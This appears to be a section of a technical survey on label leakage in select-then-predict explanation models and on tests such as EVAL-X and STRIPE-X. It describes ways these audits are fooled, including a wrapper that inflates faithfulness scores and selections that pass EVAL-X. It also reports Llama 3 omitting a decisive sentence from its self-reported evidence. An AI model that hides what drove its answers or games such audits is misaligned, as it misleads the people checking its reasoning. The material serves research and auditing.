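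Zaidan and Eisner fitted their model to the highlights and found that annotators tended to include words that supported the label and leave out words that supported the opposite one. A supervised selector that reproduces this habit gives the predictor one-sided evidence for whichever label the selector favors. The predictor may then be far more confident than the words themselves justify.

However, the highlighted words don't always reveal which label the annotator had in mind. In a pilot study by Zaidan and colleagues, two annotators chose the label themselves and then justified it. Four passages that one marked as reasons for "positive" overlapped with passages that the other marked as reasons for "negative". One began "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together". The number of highlights also varies by annotator. One averaged 5 per review and another 11. A selector trained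 on one annotator's highlights, as here, may learn that person's habits along with the task.

### Whether supervision suppresses hidden codes

Training on human highlights should make some hidden label codes less likely. For example, a selector that signaled positive reviews by selecting full stops would match the highlights very poorly, so the highlight loss would push it away from that solution.

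This protection is limited in joint training because the selector can add a code to an otherwise good selection. Zheng and colleagues make this point about an earlier method for preventing such codes. A selector can output all the evidence the method requires and still signal the label with the first word or two of the text, as in their original construction, so the predictor needs only those extra words.

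A selector trained on human highlights can still encode the label in its choice of extra words, and in long texts this barely lowers its agreement with the highlights. Annotators marked about 9% of the words in the Movie Reviews training set, or roughly 72 words per review. A selector that copied all of them and added one or two more would still have a token F1 of about 0.99. In e-SNLI, where highlights average about six words, one extra word would lower token F1 to 0.92 and two would lower it to 0.86. The highlight loss therefore discourages such codes more strongly in short texts. Joint training may not produce this particular code, though, since the predictor can usually get the label from the highlighted words anyway.

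The highlight loss does reward the selector for learning the annotators' own codes, the patterns in their highlights that reveal the label. The most reliable of these are also easy for a predictor to use. In e-SNLI, it only needs to check whether the selection includes anything from the first sentence. Training on human highlights therefore probably reduces leakage where annotators mark the same words for every label, and increases it where the label determines what they mark.

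### Evidence from models trained on highlights

There appears to be no published mask-only test of a supervised selector. The closest evidence is a classifier's near-perfect accuracy on e-SNLI highlights, which Carton and colleagues attribute to label leakage. But that test used highlights from annotators rather than from a selector, and the classifier received the words as well as their positions.

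Carton and colleagues also gave the human highlights to the predictors of their select-then-predict models, which offers a more indirect clue. The table shows how often each predictor got the label right:

| Dataset | Ordinary BERT | Predictor trained with an unsupervised selector | Predictor trained with a supervised selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 73.9% | 85.0% | 89.4% |
| FEVER | 89.4% | 88.7% | 91.1% |
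| MultiRC | 73.9% | 71.2% | 70.8% |

On e-SNLI, most of the improvement over ordinary BERT came without any training on highlights, probably because the predictor had adapted to text with gaps. Training the selector on highlights added 4.4 points. It added nothing on MultiRC, where the highlights are the same for true and false answers. This pattern would be expected if the e-SNLI predictor had learned to read the annotators' rule from its selector. But the training also added 2.4 points on FEVER, which has no such rule, so the predictors may instead have adapted to the kind of words people mark.

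The rule could also help explain why DeYoung and colleagues' pipeline did so much worse on e-SNLI than their supervised joint model. The pipeline's predictor was trained on human highlights, where a highlighted word in the first sentence always rules out "neutral". At test time, a single word wrongly selected from the first sentence of a neutral pair could have misled the predictor. Nobody seems to have checked whether the pipeline's errors follow this pattern.

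A direct test would be easy to run. One could train Carton and colleagues' model with and without highlights, keep only the masks, and train a small classifier to predict the label from them. If the argument from the annotation rules is right, the classifier trained on the supervised selector's masks should do far better than chance on e-SNLI, but hardly better than always guessing the more common answer on MultiRC.

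## Tests for hidden label information and how they can be fooled

A classifier that reads only masks can detect a label encoded in the positions of the selected words, but it would probably miss a selector that reveals the label by choosing praise over criticism. To detect such a selector, researchers compare the model's own predictor with a second predictor that was not trained on the selector's choices. The best-known test of this kind is EVAL-X, which Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues introduced in *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) along with a training method called REAL-X.

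### Why joint training rewards a code

Jethani and colleagues prove that a jointly trained model with a length penalty does best by selecting at most one word per text. The proof assumes that the text fully determines the label and has at least as many words as there are labels. In the film review, the selector could predict the label itself, then pass on only "The" if the label is positive and nothing if it is negative. The predictor would be as accurate as with "acting is superb", and the length penalty would be lower. If the label is uncertain, different masks can stand for different levels of confidence, and even a nine-word review has 512 possible masks.

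Real models come close to this. L2X trains a selector and a predictor jointly and lets the designer fix how much to select. When the selector could pick only one pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, the predictor still classified 96.0% of the digits correctly.

A second proof concerns features that matter only because they determine which other features are relevant. For example, to predict whether a patient with chest pain will die, a model might need a heart scan if troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal and a chest X-ray if it is normal. A selector can give the predictor the right image and leave out the troponin value, because the predictor can tell from the type of image whether troponin was normal.

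The one-word result depends on the length penalty, which supervised selectors often don't use. The troponin result is more relevant to these selectors, because annotators have little reason to highlight a word that matters only through its effect on other words.

### How EVAL-X and REAL-X work

EVAL-X is a separate classifier trained to predict the label from randomly masked text. A coin flip decides whether to keep or hide each word, so which words are hidden reveals nothing about the label. A well-trained EVAL-X therefore estimates the probability of the label given the visible words alone. An auditor then runs it on the selections of the model under test. If the model's own predictor does much better on the same selections, it is probably using label information encoded in the choice of words.

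A new classifier trained on the selections would not work as a test, because it could learn the selector's code just as the original predictor did.

REAL-X uses the same idea during training. Its predictor trains only on random subsets of the features, and its selector learns to pick a few features from which that predictor can predict the label. The predictor cannot learn a code hidden in the selector's choices because it never trains on them.

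The table gives the results for handwritten digits. BASE-X is a control that uses the same optimization method as REAL-X but trains its two parts jointly.

| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of EVAL-X on the same selections |
|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |

With ten digits, 11.4% is about chance. The most useful comparison is between REAL-X and BASE-X, since they differ mainly in how the predictor learns. On chest X-rays showing either an enlarged or a normal heart, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0% under EVAL-X, again close to chance.

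One weakness of EVAL-X is that its coin flips keep about half of the input. A digit image has 784 pixels, so EVAL-X nearly always trains on between 350 and 434 of them and almost never on just one. Its low score on a tiny selection could therefore be partly due to a lack of similar training inputs. This hardly matters for L2X, because nobody could recognize a digit from one pixel. It matters more for a text selector that keeps 10% of the words, so an auditor should also train the evaluator on subsets of that size.

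Accuracy can also hide a leak. In the Iran example, EVAL-X should give "negative" a probability of 0.54 when it receives "disappointed", while the model's predictor gives it 0.90. Both predict "negative", so both are correct on the same 180 of the 200 reviews in which the selector picked that word. Only the probabilities show that the selector's choice added information about the label.

### Explanations made by someone who knows the label

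Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, examine explanation methods that take a label as input and look for features that support it. They prove that if such a method receives the true label, its explanation can predict that label better than the full input does. Suppose a discharge summary states that a patient "denies chest pain", and the full text implies a 55% chance of readmission. An explanation that leaves out "denies" might imply an 80% chance.

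A method that never receives the true label cannot beat the full input on average, but it can still exaggerate in individual cases if it selects only evidence that supports the model's predicted label.

The researchers tested seven label-dependent methods on heart recordings, retinal images and discharge summaries. When given the true label, many of these methods let an evaluator predict better from the most important features than from the whole input, on all three datasets. The researchers' alternatives, which try to preserve the probabilities of all labels, mostly avoided this. When the label-dependent methods were given the predicted label instead, they performed about as well as the alternatives on the discharge summaries. The best of them had an average log-likelihood of −0.614, compared with −0.618 for the best alternative. REAL-X failed to train on the discharge summaries with any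 of five settings, so its good results on images may not carry over to language.

People usually use the true label when they highlight text, while a supervised selector usually chooses text without it. One could therefore test the highlights before training on them by checking whether an evaluator predicts the label better from the highlights than from the full text.

If a model does better with the highlights than with the full texts, that is a warning sign of leakage but not proof. In Carton and colleagues' experiments, BERT did better with MultiRC's highlights than with the full texts, even though those highlights are the same for true and false answers. The highlights probably helped by removing distracting text.

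### Raising the scores without improving the explanations

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) tested whether good scores require good explanations. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being useful once people optimize for it.

The first attack targeted ERASER's pair of faithfulness scores. It wrapped an ordinary classifier in a detector that classifies each input as a complete text, a selection alone, or a text with the selection removed. The wrapper leaves the classifier's answer unchanged for complete texts, raises the probability of the predicted label to 1 for a selection alone, and lowers it to 0 for a text with the selection removed.

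If a classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.70 for a full review and 0.40 without the selected words, its comprehensiveness is 0.30. The wrapper reduces the second probability to zero, which raises comprehensiveness to 0.70, although a user would get the same prediction and explanation as before.

On Movie Reviews, this trick raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based explanations from 0.18 to 0.89 while the classifier's F1 stayed at 92.4. The comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that LIME scored without the wrapper. Sufficiency improved much less on these reviews because the classifier was already confident when given only the selections.

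This wrapper has to be built deliberately, but a model trained on ERASER's scores, as UNIREX is, could learn a milder version of the same behaviour.

Hsia and colleagues then built selections that encode the label and tried to get them past EVAL-X. They counted how much more often each word occurs in reviews with one label than in reviews with the other. An ordinary classifier predicted each review's label, and a rule then picked the words in the review that were most typical of that label, using nothing else from the classifier. They treated a drop of more than 10% from the model's accuracy of 92.5% as a sign that EVAL-X had detected the encoded label.

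| Words selected | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of EVAL-X | 61.5% | 77.6% | 83.7% | 89.4% | 91.7% | 92.4% |

With ten words, the selections barely passed. The 83.7% is an average over five versions of EVAL-X with a standard deviation of 5.4 points, so the selections would probably have failed with some versions. With 20 words or more, they passed comfortably.

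Someone with access to EVAL-X can do this with a single word, by trying the words in a review until one produces the desired answer. To do it without access, the researchers trained four copies of EVAL-X and selected the word by a vote among them. The real EVAL-X then reached 84.0%, compared with 89.0% for the model.

EVAL-X's result for the first set of selections was correct in one sense, because words typical of positive reviews do suggest a positive label. But it did not detect that the classifier had already predicted the label, possibly for other reasons. Zheng and colleagues' disguised selector works the same way. This is a serious gap for auditing supervised selectors, because highlights in film reviews train them to pick such words.

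### Later definitions of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define encoding much as Oosterhuis and colleagues define label leakage. They show that it occurs exactly when two conditions hold for some selection:

1. The selected words do not settle whether the selector would choose them.
2. The label's probabilities differ between texts where it chooses them and texts where it does not.

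The Iran selector meets both conditions. Among reviews that contain the word "disappointed", it picks the word in some and not in others. 90% of the reviews where it picks the word are negative, compared with 45% of the reviews where it leaves the word out.

Puli and colleagues also distinguish two standards for a test. A weak detector never gives its best possible score to a selection that encodes the label. A strong detector scores every selection that encodes the label below every selection that does not. They prove that EVAL-X meets only the weak standard.

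A small example based on theirs shows why. The input is three coin flips. If the third coin lands heads, the label copies the first coin 90% of the time; otherwise it copies the second 90% of the time. The score below is the average log probability that a perfect EVAL-X gives to the correct label, so values closer to zero are better.

| What the selector passes on | Encodes the label? | EVAL-X score |
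|---|---|---|
| All three coins | No | −0.33 |
| Whichever of the first two coins the label copies | Yes | −0.44 |
| Always the first coin | No | −0.61 |
| Always the third coin | No | −0.69 |

The second selector leaves out the coin that determined its selection, yet it gets a better EVAL-X score than both of the one-coin selectors that do not encode the label. A designer who requires short selections and picks the selector with the best EVAL-X score can therefore end up with one that encodes the label.

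REAL-X had this problem. When limited to one feature, it reproduced the hidden-coin pattern on at least 80% of inputs in a simulation and on every input in a task with cat and dog pictures. Training a supervised selector against a REAL-X predictor might fail for a similar reason. The highlights limit what the selector may show, so if annotators never mark "Iran", the selector has to leave that word out even when it uses it.

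To get a strong detector, Puli and colleagues subtract a penalty for the leak:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X score − α · information about the label in the selector's choice, given the selected words

Another classifier estimates the second term by predicting whether the selector would choose a given set of words, with and without the label as input. With two equally common labels, any selection that does not encode the label should score at least ln 0.5, or −0.69.

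They used this test on the language model Llama 3. Each text read "My day was … and the movie was …" with two adjectives filled in, followed by either "that is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". They explicitly told Llama 3 to judge the sentiment about the movie and list all the words it had relied on. In more than 70% of cases, it listed the adjective that described the movie but not the sentence that determined which adjective that was. Its explanations scored −2.78. The texts were artificial, but the omission is the same as in the troponin example.

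The test is sensitive to errors in estimating the leak. The researchers set α to 20, so an honest selection with an EVAL-X score of −0.40 would fall below −0.69 if the classifiers overestimated the leak by only 0.015. They chose 20 because it separated known cases correctly, but it might not suit another dataset.

### Attempts to prevent codes in 2025 and 2026

Liu and colleagues add a second selector, called the attacker, to a jointly trained text model. The attacker selects words from a text to make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker can make it mislabel a negative review by selecting a full stop from it. The predictor then learns to treat the attacker's selections as uninformative by giving each label the same probability.

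They motivate this with an experiment on beer reviews. A predictor trained on a random-looking 10% of each text reached about 95% accuracy on its training data, while a predictor trained on full texts got only about 58% from the same fragments. But the first predictor did much worse on new reviews, so it had probably memorized many of the training fragments. Accuracy on training texts is therefore poor evidence of a code for an audit.

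The attacker could also help audit a finished model, but someone would have to read the selections it finds to tell codes from real evidence. For example, in "The plot is thin but the acting is superb", it could make the predictor output "negative" by selecting "The plot is thin", which is real criticism.

In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) trace one kind of leak to the fixed value, usually zero, that replaces removed features. A predictor trained jointly with the selector can learn to use that value as a signal. Their method instead replaces removed features with random values drawn from the data, so the predictor cannot easily detect which features are missing, and the selector and predictor can still be trained together.

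In artificial data where one feature determined which of the others mattered, Hide&Seek and REAL-X identified that feature in 100% of cases, compared with about 51% for INVASE and 58% for L2X. Hide&Seek took 5 seconds to run, and REAL-X took 76.

Ellinson and colleagues used tables of numbers, images and gene data, and their method would be harder to apply to text. Random words in the gaps would rarely fit the sentence, so a predictor could learn to recognize them. The theoretical guarantee requires replacements that fit the selected features, so for text a language model would probably have to fill the gaps.

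### How to audit a supervised selector

These results suggest four checks for a supervised selector. An example with invented numbers shows how they could work together. A model classifies 1,000 new film reviews, half of them positive, and gets 900 right. Its selector learned from human highlights, and its selections match them well.

**Masks alone.** The auditor trains a small classifier to predict the model's answer from the masks and compares its accuracy with that of always guessing the more common answer. The test is also worth repeating on the same model trained without highlights. In the invented case, the classifier is right 52% of the time and guessing is right 50%. Sampling error is about 1.6 points, so the model passes.

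A pass means this classifier found no code in the positions or number of selected words, but the selector could still leak the label by choosing between praise and criticism. A failure would show that the mask carries information about the label. To find out whether the predictor uses this information, the auditor could move the same words to other positions and see whether the prediction changes.

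Next, the auditor trains an independent classifier on random subsets of words, including short ones and unbroken spans like those people highlight, and tests it on the selector's choices. It gets 860 of the 1,000 reviews right, only four percentage points below the model, so the model passes again if accuracy is the only measure. But the classifier's average probability for its answers is just 0.65. On random subsets of similar length, answers with that probability are right about 65% of the time. On the selector's choices, the classifier is right 86% of the time, which suggests that the selector chose those words partly because of the label.

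Because the classifier is well calibrated on random subsets, a failure is good evidence of leakage. A pass would show that the selected words support the answer about as strongly as the model's confidence implies, but not that they determined the answer, because Hsia and colleagues' typical-word selections could also pass.

**Edits to unselected words.** The auditor changes words outside the selection in ways that should not affect the correct label. Substituting synonyms is a weak test. A better one replaces words that are associated with one label in the training data but that annotators never highlighted, such as country names. Here, 400 reviews mention a country outside the selection. Replacing it with another country changes the model's prediction in 72 of them (18%), compared with 2% when a character's first name is replaced as a control.

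The predictor never receives the country, so the change in prediction must come through the selector. This failure is the most useful result of the audit because it identifies a specific influence that the explanations leave out. If only the selection changed, the selector might just have dropped a borderline word. Passing the test would rule out this kind of influence only for the words that the auditor tried.

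**Texts that the model gets wrong.** Finally, the auditor scores the 100 wrong predictions separately, because the overall average mostly reflects the right ones. Token F1 is 0.72 for right predictions and 0.66 for wrong ones, so the selections match human highlights almost as well when the model is wrong. The independent predictor disagrees with the model on 80 of the 900 right predictions (9%) but on 40 of the 100 wrong ones. In those 40 reviews, it predicts the gold label from the selected words alone, while the model predicts the other label.

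This is a failure because a reader of the explanations would see good reasons for a label that the model did not choose. If the independent predictor had agreed with the model about equally often in both groups, the explanations would at least have shown words that support the mistaken answer. Those words would help a reader question that answer, though they might not have caused the mistake.

An auditor should run all four checks after training and deny the developers access to the independent predictor, since anyone who can query it can select words that produce the desired prediction.

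### Why reading the selections is not enough

A person reading the selections in the invented case would probably approve of nearly all of them, because they contain ordinary praise and criticism and never mention a country. The problem shows in how the selections vary across hundreds of reviews and in how they would change if the text were slightly different.

Inspecting selections by eye can work for selectors that were not trained on highlights. In the 2021 study by Jethani and colleagues, two radiologists ranked four methods' selections on 50 chest X-rays by whether they contained enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, compared with 2.29 to 3.57 for the three jointly trained methods, and REAL-X also came first under EVAL-X. The jointly trained methods had often left out the edges of the heart, and nothing in their training had encouraged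 them to show what a doctor would look for. Training on highlights does encourage this, so a supervised selector can learn to make selections that look right to a reader whether or not they also leak the label.
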